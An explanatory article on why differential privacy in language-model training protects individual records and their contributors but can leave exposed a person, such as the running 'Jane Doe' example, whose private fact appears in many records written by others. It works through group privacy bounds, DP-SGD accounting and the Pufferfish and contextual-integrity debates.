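# Why differential privacy hides single records but not the people a text mentions

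## What differential privacy promises and whom a text can expose

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any single item in the data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 so that keepers of statistical databases could publish totals without exposing anyone in them. The usual way to meet the limit is to add enough random noise to hide whether any given item was in the data. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) lists uses by the US Census Bureau, Google, Apple and Microsoft. Engineers now also apply it when training language models, the programs behind chatbots, because these models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word.

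Text raises a difficulty that a survey table does not, because a row in the table holds one respondent's answers, while an email can hold information about anyone its writer chooses to mention. Suppose a company trains a language model on its staff's emails, and k of those emails mention the diagnosis of an employee, Jane Doe. Her colleagues wrote all k of them. One was arranging cover for her shifts, and another was organising a card.

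### Tokens, training and records

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of numbers that training adjusts. The training program runs the model on a passage from the data and computes a loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Moving every parameter slightly against the gradient makes the actual next token more probable next time.

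If a passage reads "Jane Doe is off on Thursdays for her MS treatment", one correction during training makes "MS" slightly more probable after similar words. Other emails that report the same fact in different words can move the parameters in much the same direction.

Differential privacy protects records, and someone has to decide what counts as a record. In a table it is a row, but in text the decision is fairly arbitrary. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that Wikipedia can enter training as whole articles or as separate paragraphs, and that the two choices give different guarantees under the same name. Paragraphs are easier to protect because splitting the articles creates more records, but the protection is weaker. They add that most papers on private synthetic text do not discuss this choice.

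A record in differential privacy can be very different from a document. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start. The team packed the training text into sequences of 1,024 tokens and treated each sequence as a record, so several short documents could share one record and a long document could span many. Their sampling could also draw the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences then counted as separate records.

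Specialists call the protected item the unit of privacy. The simplest choice, which is enough for Jane's case, is to count each email as one record, however many people it mentions.

### The definition

Two datasets are neighbouring if they are identical except for one record. Let M be the whole randomised procedure that turns a dataset into something for release; here M is the training run and its output is a model. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, with the Greek letters read as epsilon and delta, if for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′, and for every set S of possible outputs,

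Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S can be any set of models, such as all those that complete "Jane Doe suffers from" correctly. The probability of S with a given record in the data is at most e^ε times its probability without that record, plus δ. The bound also holds with the two datasets swapped, so leaving the record out cannot raise the probability by more than that either.

At ε = 2 the factor is about 7.4, so an outcome with a 1 in 1,000 chance without the record has at most about a 7.4 in 1,000 chance with it. At ε = 0.1 the maximum is about 1.1 in 1,000. δ is a small allowance for cases where the factor alone does not hold, and practitioners usually set it below one divided by the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues regard values of ε under ten as reasonable and values under one as strong. Near and Darais (2023) are more cautious in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential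 Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, which issued a final version in March 2025. They accept ε ≤ 1 as strong in most cases and describe the evidence on larger values as unclear, although organisations have used values as high as 20.

Comparing two values of ε also requires knowing which definition of neighbouring datasets applies to each. Neighbouring datasets may differ by adding or removing a record, swapping one record for another, or blanking one out. At the same ε, the swapping definition is about twice as strong as the add-or-remove definition, since a swap amounts to a removal and an addition.

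The guarantee is strong within its scope. It holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows every other record in the dataset. Nothing people later do with the model, including prompting or analyzing it, can weaken the guarantee as long as nobody goes back to the original data.

But the formula limits only the difference that a record makes. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) give the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer, which leads an insurer to raise a smoker's premiums. They argue that the study did not leak the smoker's information, because it would have reached the same conclusion without him. That seems right for a finding about smokers in general, but the formula has no term for what a finding is about. If a model would have learned a fact without a given record, learning it does not breach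 that record's privacy, even if the fact is about Jane Doe.

### One step of private training

The standard way to train a neural network under this definition is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave it the form that most later work follows. One step goes like this:

1. **Sample.** From N records, draw a batch by including each record independently with probability q = L/N, where L is the batch size to expect on average.
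2. **Clip.** Compute a separate gradient g for each record in the batch and measure its length ‖g‖. Replace g by g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where C is a fixed threshold. Gradients longer than C shrink to length C, and shorter ones stay as they are.
3. **Add noise.** Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by L.
4. **Update.** Move the parameters a small distance against this noisy average.

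Clipping limits how much any one record can change the sum of the gradients, so that the noise can hide the change. With C = 1, a record whose gradient has length 5 contributes a gradient of length 1, and a record whose gradient has length 0.4 contributes it unchanged. Adding or removing any one record can therefore move the sum by at most 1. If σ is 4, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 4, so the movement is hard to see. Ordinary training often clips too, but after averaging, which doesn't limit how much of the average comes from one unusual record. Clipping each record requires computing its gradient separately, which *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practitioners' guide, identifies as the slowest part of DP-SGD.

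The threshold C applies to each record separately. If three emails about Jane fall into the same batch, three clipped gradients enter the sum, each with length up to C.

A single noisy step reveals very little about a record, but training repeats the step many thousands of times, and the small losses add up. Privacy accounting calculates the total, ε, from the sampling probability q, the noise multiplier σ, the number of steps T, a chosen δ and the convention for neighbouring datasets. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.00001, the accountant of Abadi and colleagues gives ε of about 1.26, while an older theorem gives 9.34 for the same training run. The figures differ only because the newer proof is tighter. A reported ε is an upper bound on the privacy loss, and its size depends partly on the quality of the proof.

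VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of about 0.614. For a δ of roughly one in nine billion, the privacy accountant computed ε = 2. This little noise per step can be enough because the dataset had 13 trillion tokens, so any one sequence had only a slight chance of entering a given batch.

The privacy accountant takes no input about what the records contain. In Jane's example, the company would get the same ε whether its emails mentioned her diagnosis ten times or never.

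### Membership inference and extraction

Attackers can want two rather different things from a trained model. In membership inference, the attacker has a particular record in hand and tries to work out whether it was in the training data. Differential privacy translates directly into a limit on this attack. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal state it in terms of two error rates, the false alarms P_FP (declaring an absent record present) and the misses P_FN (declaring a present record absent):

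e^ε · P_FP + P_FN ≥ 1 − δ,

and the same again with the two rates exchanged. Take ε = 2 and a negligible δ. An attacker who accepts false alarms in 1% of cases can then catch at most about 7.4% of the records that really were there. This is a good deal of protection. But an attacker content to balance the two errors could, as far as the formula goes, bring both down to about 12%, which is far better than a coin toss. Few real attackers come near the bound, since it allows for one who knows every other record and sees every intermediate state of the training run.

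Extraction means getting a model to output text or personal details from its training data. The attacker may start without any record. Sinha and colleagues tested for one form of extraction, the copying of passages, by giving the model 50 tokens from a training sequence and checking whether its next 50 tokens matched the original, either exactly or within an edit distance of 10%.

The model can harm Jane without copying a passage from the emails, for example by correctly completing "Jane Doe has been diagnosed with". An attacker may also be unable to tell whether one particular email, say the one about the card, was in the training data, and still get the diagnosis out of the model, because nine other emails contain it. If membership inference fails on each record, that is therefore weaker evidence of Jane's safety than it first appears.

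### Contributor and data subject

A record's contributor is the person who wrote or supplied it, and its data subject is the person it is about. In the tables for which Dwork and her colleagues designed differential privacy, these are usually the same person. Dwork and Roth begin with a data holder's promise to a data subject that "You will not be affected, adversely or otherwise" by letting the holder use your data. Intuitively, they suggest, each row of the database contains a single individual's data. If that is true, protecting every row protects every person.

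The NIST draft gave practitioners the same description, that the chance of any outcome is about the same whether or not you contribute your data. World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group, objected to the word "contribute" in its comments. It argued that data subjects rarely contribute their data, because businesses and agencies collect it, often without their effective knowledge. The Forum was concerned with wording and mainly had data brokers in mind, but its objection fits a collection of emails fairly well, since Jane's colleagues contributed the emails and she has no contribution to withhold.

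Near and Darais explain the promise of differential privacy by comparing two worlds. In the real world, a person, X, lives in a city, owns a smartphone and uses social media. In the other, X lives in an off-grid cabin and nobody else knows that X exists. They say differential privacy makes outcomes about equally likely in both. That is a fair description when one row holds everything the dataset contains about X. It doesn't fit Jane if ten colleagues have written emails about her, because deleting any one email leaves what the others wrote about her in the dataset.

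Enlarging the unit of privacy to everything one contributor wrote, which is called user-level differential privacy, doesn't solve the problem either. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) notes that this guarantee concerns the data written by an individual user. Jane wrote nothing, so her own data is not what it protects. Ponomareva and colleagues acknowledge a very similar case, in which several family members separately discuss one relative's medical condition. They reply that the guarantee weakens gradually as more people mention the condition, through a property called group privacy, and that some protection remains if only a handful do. The amount of protection depends on ε and on how many people mention it.

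When only one email states Jane's diagnosis (k = 1), removing it leaves a dataset without the diagnosis, and differential privacy keeps the released model close, in distribution, to one trained on that dataset. When ten emails state it (k = 10), every neighbouring dataset still contains at least nine of them. The company would train the model the same way and report the same ε in both cases, but the guarantee for Jane's diagnosis is weaker when k is 10.

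## What the proof covers when a fact appears in one record and in many

The effect of k is easiest to see in a release much simpler than a language model. Suppose the company counts the emails that mention Jane Doe's multiple sclerosis, adds random noise, and publishes only the result. One email changes the count by at most 1. Dwork and Roth show that Laplace noise with scale 1/ε then gives ε-differential privacy with δ = 0. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off evenly on both sides. At ε = 1, the noise moves the count by more than 3 only about 5% of the time.

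Suppose ten emails mention Jane's illness (k = 10), and an attacker concludes that she is ill whenever the published number is above 5. The number is above 5 with probability 99.7%, compared with 0.3% if no email mentioned her illness, so the attacker is almost always right. If one of the ten emails is deleted, the true count is nine and the probability falls to 99.1%. The guarantee covers only this change from 99.7% to 99.1%. It holds, because the chance of a number below 5 rises from 0.34% to 0.92%, a factor of e ≈ 2.7, which is the most that ε = 1 allows. The attacker can still infer Jane's diagnosis from the published number, even though the privacy mechanism has worked correctly.

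With k = 1, the same release protects her fairly well. The attacker's best rule is to guess that the email exists if the released number is above one half, which happens 70% of the time if the email exists and 30% of the time if it does not.

### Group privacy, step by step

The loss of protection between k = 1 and k = 10 has a general formula, and the proof needs only the definition. Let D₀ be the dataset with all k emails about Jane, D₁ the same dataset with one of them deleted, D₂ with two deleted, and so on down to D_k, which has none. Any two consecutive datasets are neighbours. Write p_j for the probability that training on D_j gives a model in the set S, for instance a model that completes "Jane Doe suffers from" correctly. The definition gives

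p₀ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ, and also p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₂ + δ.

Putting the second inequality into the first gives

p₀ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

Each further email multiplies the whole right-hand side by e^ε and adds another δ, so after k emails

p₀ ≤ e^(kε) · p_k + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) · δ.

This result, called group privacy, compares the actual model with one trained on no emails about Jane, which is the comparison she cares about. The sum in brackets has k terms, none larger than e^((k−1)ε), so Dwork and Roth state more compactly that a method that is (ε, δ)-differentially private for one record is (kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ)-differentially private for k records. *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2023) keeps the sum itself, which equals (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) and gives a somewhat smaller δ.

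Here are both versions for ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the values Google reported for VaultGemma.

| Records about one person (k) | ε for the group | δ, compact formula | δ, full sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 6 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 20 | 0.072 | 0.0084 |
| 12 | 24 | 4.7 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | 38 | 3.4 |

A probability never exceeds 1, so a guarantee with a δ of 1 or more rules nothing out. The value of δ reaches 1 at k = 12 under the compact formula and at k = 13 under the full sum.

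For a diagnosis the bound stops being useful much earlier, because of the factor e^(kε). Suppose a model trained without any email about Jane would still name her illness with probability 1 in 1,000. With one email about her in the data, the bound keeps that probability below 0.74%. The limit rises to 5.5% with two emails, 40% with three, and above 99.9% with four. A secret that is harder to guess keeps some protection over more records. For a random nine-digit number, which a model would guess by chance one time in a billion, the limit is about 0.12% after seven records and 49% after ten. The same training run can therefore protect a phone number better than an illness that affects one person in a thousand, even if both appear in the same emails.

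Dwork and Roth offer a rule of thumb for a similar case, a social network in which the protected item is one friendship. An analyst should be unable to conclude anything about a set of up to 1/ε friendships. Applied to emails about Jane, the rule would cover ten of them at ε = 0.1. At ε = 2 the limit is half an email, so the rule doesn't cover even one, and ε = 2 is already well outside the range where the definition makes two datasets nearly indistinguishable.

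All of these figures are upper bounds. Group privacy shows how much leakage the proof fails to rule out, and experiments are needed to measure how much actually occurs. A δ of 0.46 at k = 12 doesn't mean that the model has a 46% chance of exposing anyone, and a model that reveals nothing can still have a bound above 99.9%.

The guarantee is also partly meant to weaken as the number of records grows. Dwork and Roth give the example of a survey whose respondents are all cancer patients. If healthy teenagers replaced them all, the survey should give a different answer about how many respondents regularly run three miles. If a method hid the joint effect of any number of records, we could learn nothing from its results. But the formula counts records regardless of whom they describe, so the guarantee weakens as much for ten emails about Jane as for ten patients in a medical study.

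### Why the loss is proportional to k

Privacy losses usually accumulate more slowly than this. When a training run uses one record in many steps, the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, at least while each step's loss is small. Dwork and Roth note that these savings cannot carry over in the same way to groups of records.

DP-SGD illustrates the reason. Suppose a record pushes the model one unit in the same direction in each of 100 steps. The pushes add up to 100 units, but the noise in each step is independent and partly cancels, so the total noise is only 10 times that of a single step. Relative to the noise, the record is 10 times as visible as it would be after one step. If 100 records each push one unit in the same direction within one step, the pushes also add up to 100 units, but there is only one step's noise to hide them, so their combined push is 100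 times as visible as a single record's.

That argument requires the records' effects to point in the same direction. Ghazi and colleagues prove a better bound when a person's m records are independent draws from the same source as everybody else's. Swapping them for another person's records then usually multiplies ε by about √m, where the general rule gives m, roughly because unrelated effects partly cancel, as noise does. The improvement doesn't hold for every dataset, so Ghazi and colleagues had to add a test that stops their algorithm from answering when the data are close to an unfavourable case.

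Jane's emails look much more like the unfavourable case. Unlike a random sample of office correspondence, they share one rare fact about one person, and to the extent that training responds to this fact, it responds in much the same direction each time. The √m rule may well hold for the average employee's ordinary emails about meetings, but that would do little to protect a person whose diagnosis appears in several emails.

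### Tighter accounting for a training run

The group formula applies to any differentially private method, so it can't use the details of a particular one. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) gives a calculation specific to DP-SGD that takes the same inputs as ordinary privacy accounting, plus the group size k.

If each of the k records enters a batch independently with probability q, the number that enter follows a binomial distribution. For k = 7 and q = 1%, no record about Jane enters 93.2% of batches, exactly one enters 6.6%, and two or more enter 0.2%. Clipping limits each record's gradient to length C, so j records can move the sum by at most j·C. At each step, an attacker trying to tell the two datasets apart must decide whether the noisy sum comes from a distribution centred on zero or from a mixture of distributions centred on 0, C, 2C and so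 on up to kC, weighted by those binomial probabilities. Ganesh computes the privacy loss for one step and combines it over all the steps.

Some training programs fix the batch size instead. Each of Jane's records then replaces someone else's, which can double the movement. Ganesh's calculation includes this too.

To guarantee a given δ for a group, the general formula requires the single-record guarantee at a far smaller δ, sometimes too small for the software to compute reliably. Ganesh reports that Google's TensorFlow Privacy library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more in a run with 2,000 steps, q = 1/100, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The direct calculation avoids this problem. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) replaced the general formula with tighter accounting in a later version of their experiments in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*.

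But tighter accounting mostly improves the bound on δ. In Ganesh's plots, k times the single-record ε is a lower bound on the group's true ε at the same δ. By that measure, if δ stays at 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, seven records at VaultGemma's setting would have an ε of at least 14 however tight the accounting, compared with 2 for a single record.

Ganesh's result is exact for a worst case in which the attacker sees the model after every step, the k sensitive records all push the model in the same direction, and the other records do not push it at all. An attacker who can only query the finished model has less information. But it is plausible that the sensitive records push in the same direction when they all repeat one fact.

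### What goes into epsilon

Ganesh's method needs k as an input. Ordinary accounting doesn't use k because it ignores what the records contain. If q is 1%, it assumes each email about Jane has a 1% chance of entering a batch, but the chance that at least one of ten such emails enters is 9.6%.

The reported ε can therefore improve while a person's exposure stays about the same. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) tabulates ε for different dataset sizes, with a noise multiplier of 1 and an expected batch of 1,000. After a million steps, ε is 8.13 for a dataset of a million items and 0.88 for a dataset of a billion, both at a δ that shrinks as the dataset grows. The larger dataset has a lower ε because each item is a thousand times less likely to enter a batch. Jane benefits from this too if the number of mentions of her stays at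 ten. But if the extra data mention her at the same rate, her 10,000 mentions together enter batches as often as the ten did before.

McMahan and colleagues wanted to train a model to predict the next word on phone keyboards. They judged protection for single examples insufficient for language, since one person may type a sensitive phrase several times. They considered using group privacy to derive a guarantee for a whole user from the single-example guarantee, but rejected this because ε would become too large. Chua and colleagues point out that in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, people with more records get weaker protection under the same record-level ε. In their version of the Enron corpus, about 500,000 emails by employees of the failed energy company, the median sender has two training records and the most prolific has 5,049.

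Suppose neighbouring datasets differ by swapping one record for another. Changing "MS" to "flu" in one email then produces a neighbouring dataset, so the record-level ε covers the whole change. It would also cover an email that used Jane's name thirty times. (Under the add-or-remove definition, the bound for changing one email can be as high as 2ε.) If the same word also appears in a second email, hiding it requires a second swap, which adds another ε to the bound.

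The guarantee weakens much more when converted from tokens to records. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a per-entry guarantee for tables, in which neighbouring datasets differ in one attribute of one person's record, and the guarantee becomes kε for k entries. If each token is an entry, token-level differential privacy at ε = 1 implies only ε = 1,024 for a record of 1,024 tokens. That allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of e^1024, a number with 445 digits, so it gives no meaningful limit. Reaching a record-level ε of 2 by this conversion would require a token-level ε of about 0.002.

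Two developers could both report ε = 1, one for tokens and one for records, and the record-level guarantee would be much stronger. Neither guarantee would cover Jane's case at ε = 1, because ten emails that each contain "MS" once differ from ten emails without it by ten tokens and ten records, so the group formula multiplies ε by ten either way. Each of the ten emails helps an attacker who measures token-level leakage, meaning whether the model outputs the word at all.

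### The dispute over linked records

Computer scientists have argued since at least 2011 about whether cases like Jane's reveal a hidden assumption in differential privacy. That year, in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that no method can give both useful results and privacy against attackers with arbitrary background knowledge. They also showed that attackers can use links between records to learn more about a person than the value of ε suggests.

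In one of their examples, an agency has already published the exact sum of every two adjacent cells in a table of counts, so anyone who learns one cell can work out all the others. If the agency then releases each cell with independent noise, every noisy cell yields a separate estimate of the first one, and an attacker can average these estimates. With 100 cells, averaging cuts the variance of the noise by a factor of 100, even though each noisy number on its own still meets its privacy guarantee. Jane's ten emails similarly give an attacker ten readings of one fact.

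Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, turned the objection into a general framework. Whoever applies it must specify the secrets to protect, such as "Jane has MS"; the pairs of statements that an attacker should be unable to tell apart, such as that one and its negation; and a set of probability distributions over possible datasets. Each distribution θ represents what some attacker believes about how the data arose, including any links between records. A method M satisfies the definition if, for each pair of secrets s and s′, each θ and each output ω,

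Pr[M(Data) = ω | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Data) = ω | s′, θ],

and the same with s and s′ exchanged. It follows that seeing the output can multiply the attacker's odds on s against s′ by at most e^ε.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that differential privacy is equivalent to this definition when the set contains exactly the distributions in which people's records are independent. If the set includes distributions with linked records, the equivalence fails, and some differentially private methods let the odds change by more than a factor of e^ε.

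Suppose an attacker initially gives Jane a 1 in 1,000 chance of being ill, and knows that her colleagues would have written ten emails about it if she were and none otherwise. At ε = 1, a published noisy count of 10 or more multiplies the attacker's odds by e^10, about 22,000, and raises the probability of illness from 0.1% to about 96%. If there would have been only one email, a noisy count of 1 or more would raise it to only about 0.27%.

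Defenders of differential privacy object to the standard that an attacker's beliefs should barely change. Dwork's *Differential Privacy*, the paper that coined the term, traces this standard to Dalenius, who proposed in 1977 that a database should reveal nothing about an individual that one could not learn without it. Dwork showed that useful databases cannot meet this goal, and that the failure can affect even people who are not in the database. Dwork and Roth give the example of someone who believes that everybody has two left feet, and who will change their mind about every respondent after seeing almost any data on feet.

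The standard example is again the smoking study. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) calls the smoker Mary and attributes her higher premiums to the study's finding, not to her participation. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a study with applications to the 2020 US census, similarly explains that if privacy is judged by comparing beliefs before and after a release, learning general knowledge such as the link between smoking and cancer counts as a violation.

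This is a strong reply, and it also explains why one can't simply forbid learning from linked records. To someone who doesn't yet know whether smoking causes cancer, each smoker's record is evidence about all other smokers, so the records are statistically linked. Forbidding learning through these links would rule out the study.

This reply does not apply to Jane, however. Deleting every record about Mary leaves the finding that smoking causes cancer intact, but deleting every email about Jane removes her diagnosis. Dwork's argument compares what happens with and without Mary's data, which in a table with one row per person are clearly her row. Jane's data could be one email or all ten. If they are one email, the argument holds but does not help her. If they are all ten, the premise that the outcome would have been the same without her data is false.

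### The causal reply

In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) try to settle the dispute by separating association from causation. In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so both answers carry information about her. Someone who uses the result to learn about Ada gets what the three call a "double dose of information", and ε bounds this association only under an extra assumption. It is enough to assume that the answers are independent, or that the attacker already knows every answer but one.

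Tschantz and colleagues stress that the two camps agree on the mathematics. The camps disagree about whether the extra assumption, that entries are independent, belongs to differential privacy or only to one reading of it. Tschantz and colleagues propose another reading, in which one imagines changing Ada's entry by hand, as an experimenter would, while leaving everything else as it is. The probability of any output then changes by a factor of at most e^ε, however the entries relate to one another, so differential privacy read as a limit on the effect of an intervention does not require independence.

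The size of the effect depends on what the experimenter changes. Changing Ada's entry affects the output along one path. Changing her actual genetic status, before Byron's conception, affects it along two paths, through her entry and through his, and Tschantz and colleagues conclude that the effect could be up to twice as large. In Jane's case, changing one email gives one path and a limit of ε. Changing whether she fell ill would change what ten colleagues wrote, which gives ten paths and a limit of 10ε. This is the same as the group privacy bound, so the two camps agree on the size of Jane's possible exposure.

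Tschantz and colleagues connect this to computer scientist Frank McSherry's distinction between secrets about you and secrets from you. Differential privacy protects the data that come from a person, and its inventors had in mind a setting where the person controls and volunteers those data. Jane's diagnosis is a secret about her in data that come from others. The causal reading answers the objection that the theorem relies on a hidden assumption, but it also shows that the theorem doesn't protect Jane from what other people's data reveal about her. Tschantz and colleagues also advise researchers to specify which variables the bound covers, since papers disagree about what counts as an individual's data point.

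Tschantz and colleagues explain that an attacker who knows fewer records can learn more from a release that repeats basic information, even though the guarantee holds against someone who knows every record but one. For example, an attacker who has read nine of the emails about Jane learns nothing about her diagnosis from the model, while one who has read none may learn all of it.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala accept that differential privacy suits a person whose only choice is whether to withdraw their own record. They suggest that when other records carry the same information, people may want to withdraw together. Jane, for example, would have to persuade ten colleagues to withdraw with her.

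### Protecting linked records at a price

The Pufferfish definition has a serious weakness of its own, which Bai and colleagues, including Kifer, examine in 2026. It can fail completely when someone runs an analysis more than once. They construct a method that publishes two datasets, the real one and a decoy. If Jane is ill in the real data, the decoy is a random dataset in which she is well, and vice versa. The dataset in which she is ill always comes first. A reader of one release cannot tell which dataset is real, so the odds on her illness do not change and the privacy loss is zero. A second run will probably produce a different decoy but repeat the real dataset, so the reader can identify the real data and see everything in it.

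This matters for training, which consists of thousands of small releases in a row. Bai and colleagues prove that for losses under Pufferfish to add up in an orderly way, a method must also satisfy inequalities like those that define differential privacy. They advise starting from differentially private methods and using a smaller ε to account for the links between records, so after fifteen years the critics' remedy for linked records is still a form of differential privacy.

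The size of the risk-free dataset depends on how the records are linked. Bai and colleagues observe that, for an infectious disease, one patient may have affected everybody else in the dataset, so only an empty dataset would be free of risk to that patient, and a release that resembled one from an empty dataset would be useless. Jane's case is far milder, because the risk-free dataset for her lacks only the k emails. If k is 10 and the company wants her to have ε = 2, it can train with a record-level ε of 0.2. The allowance δ then grows about 29-fold over ten records, whereas it would grow about 76 million-fold at a record-level ε of 2. The lower ε requires more noise throughout training, including for all the records that have nothing to do with her.

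The company must also choose k before it trains the model. Chua and colleagues could set a limit of 2, 5 or 10 records per person in the Enron emails because they protected senders, and every email lists its sender. To do the same for Jane, the company would need to know which emails are about her, including any that refer to her as "J." or "my manager".

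## How text collections spread one person's information across other people's records

To protect all the emails about Jane together, the company first has to find them. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, by Hannah Brown, Katherine Lee and three other computer scientists, illustrates the difficulty with an invented exchange of text messages. Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob asks about the custody of her children. Later, in a separate chat, he tells Charlie about the divorce.

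Suppose the messaging service deletes everything Alice wrote, which is the change that user-level differential privacy hides. Bob's question about custody remains and reveals her secret. Deleting the whole first chat, including Bob's replies, removes the question, but the second chat, which Alice took no part in, still contains the news. Brown and colleagues considered protecting every conversation a person joins and concluded that this would still not cover what Bob tells Charlie.

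### Edges, owners and groups

Anyone who protects text one record or one contributor at a time assumes that a secret has clear boundaries, that it belongs to one person, and that the number of people who know it is known. None of these assumptions holds for the divorce.

A password begins at one character and ends at another, but the text that reveals Alice's divorce is harder to mark off. Bob's question about custody never mentions the divorce, and a reader understands it only by knowing when parents usually argue over custody. Brown and colleagues ask whether a later remark that Alice is "single" is also part of the secret. The message "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?" reveals as much as one that names her, but software would have trouble connecting it to her. Even an email address can lose its fixed format when someone spells it out in words to avoid typing the symbols.

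Differential privacy protects a whole record whatever it contains, so nobody has to identify the secret inside it, an advantage Brown and colleagues acknowledge. But when a secret spans several records, someone must decide which records belong together.

A text record can contain information that belongs to someone other than its author. In one email from the Enron corpus, an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague to set up insurance. She did not work for the company and wrote none of the emails. Other secrets belong to many people, such as the number of a company credit card that more than a hundred employees use. Information about one person can also be spread across messages by many authors. In whisper networks, which are social media groups that share private information about people outside the group, hundreds of members may write about the same outsider.

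If the wife's number occurs in only one email, record-level protection covers it, even though she contributed no data. At ε = 2 and VaultGemma's δ, training on that email can raise the chance of a model producing the number from one in a billion to at most about 7.5 in a billion. But she has no say in the matter. Brown and colleagues argue that nobody can give informed consent alone for a secret that others also hold, because the decision to share it belongs to everyone who knows it. The whisper network is a much harder case because the number of records grows with the number of people talking.

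The hardest thing to determine is the size of the group, meaning the number of records that contain one person's information. The Panama Papers were leaked legal and financial documents about shell companies, and more than 300 journalists discussed them privately for over a year before publishing. If 300 of them had each written one email naming the same source, a record-level ε of 2 would become 600 for that source under group privacy, and an ε of 0.1 would become 30. Someone training a model on those emails would have had no way of knowing that 300 was the right number. Groups grow as people confide in others, and the first person to share a piece of information cannot know how many people will eventually hear it.

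### Why repetition does not make a fact public

Stock phrases and general findings that many people have written down aren't very private, but a fact about a person can be. Brown and colleagues argue that there is no number of people beyond which a shared fact stops being sensitive. One person tells a few relatives about an illness and another tells a large support forum, and both may expect the news to stay there. The names of the journalists' sources were just as secret after a year of emails, and they remained secret after the findings came out.

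Removing duplicates from the data would not necessarily help either, because the journalists' emails were different messages about the same secret, much like the emails about Jane's shifts and her card.

This argument is based on contextual integrity, a theory developed by the information ethics scholar Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Five features describe a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the sender passes it on). Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation.

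In the email about Jane's shifts, the subject is Jane, the sender is one colleague, the recipient is another, the information is her diagnosis, and the principle is that the recipient needs it to arrange cover. If the company trains a model on this email and lets customers query it, the recipient can be any customer and the original reason no longer applies. Ten colleagues may each have had a good reason to write about Jane's illness, but that gives a customer no better claim to know about it, because the number of emails is not one of the five features.

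Sometimes only the conditions for sharing information change. A crisis line counsellor may tell the emergency services what a caller said only if the caller is a danger to someone. Brown and colleagues report that Crisis Text Line, an American helpline, had admitted sharing its data to help a for-profit company train language models for customer service. Its users had written willingly, but for a different purpose.

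Contextual integrity explains what is wrong in such cases better than differential privacy does, but it is much harder to apply. It has no quantity like ε that a training program could limit, and the text often lacks the facts it depends on. An email about Jane's shifts, for example, may not show who else was allowed to know. Brown and colleagues write that the ideal guarantee would be "secret-level", meaning that adding or removing any one secret, wherever it occurs, would barely change the model. They concede that this requires knowing where every secret begins and ends, which differential privacy was meant to make unnecessary. Three years later, Ponomareva and colleagues still called the idea unrealistic for the same reason. Systems that answer questions about text face the problem too, because facts about one person may be scattered over many sentences and documents, as Sadia, Chen and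 Roy Chowdhury (2026) note in *PIMENTO*.

### By whom and about whom

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) explain in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* that differential privacy hides who contributed a record but does not account for whom the record is about. In their example, a small group of contributors passes around the sentence "Jane Doe was diagnosed with cancer". Training with differential privacy conceals whether any particular member of the group wrote it, but the model can still reveal the diagnosis.

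The distinction also matters for Brown and colleagues' conclusion that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for public use. This rule would exclude the Enron emails, which their writers never intended for strangers and which a US federal regulator published after investigating the company. It might not exclude online reviews. In a collection of public Yelp reviews of health facilities, Lukas and colleagues found detailed accounts of a relative's disease, with times and places that could identify the relative. The reviewer intended to publish, but the relative may not have known about the review. The rule protects data subjects only if it considers their intentions as well as the author's, and web pages rarely record what data subjects wanted.

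### When protecting contributors is a fair stand-in

Lukas and colleagues nevertheless defend the usual practice. Because people, almost by definition, don't share sensitive content widely, they regard protecting the people who contribute a text as a "reasonable proxy" for protecting the people it is about.

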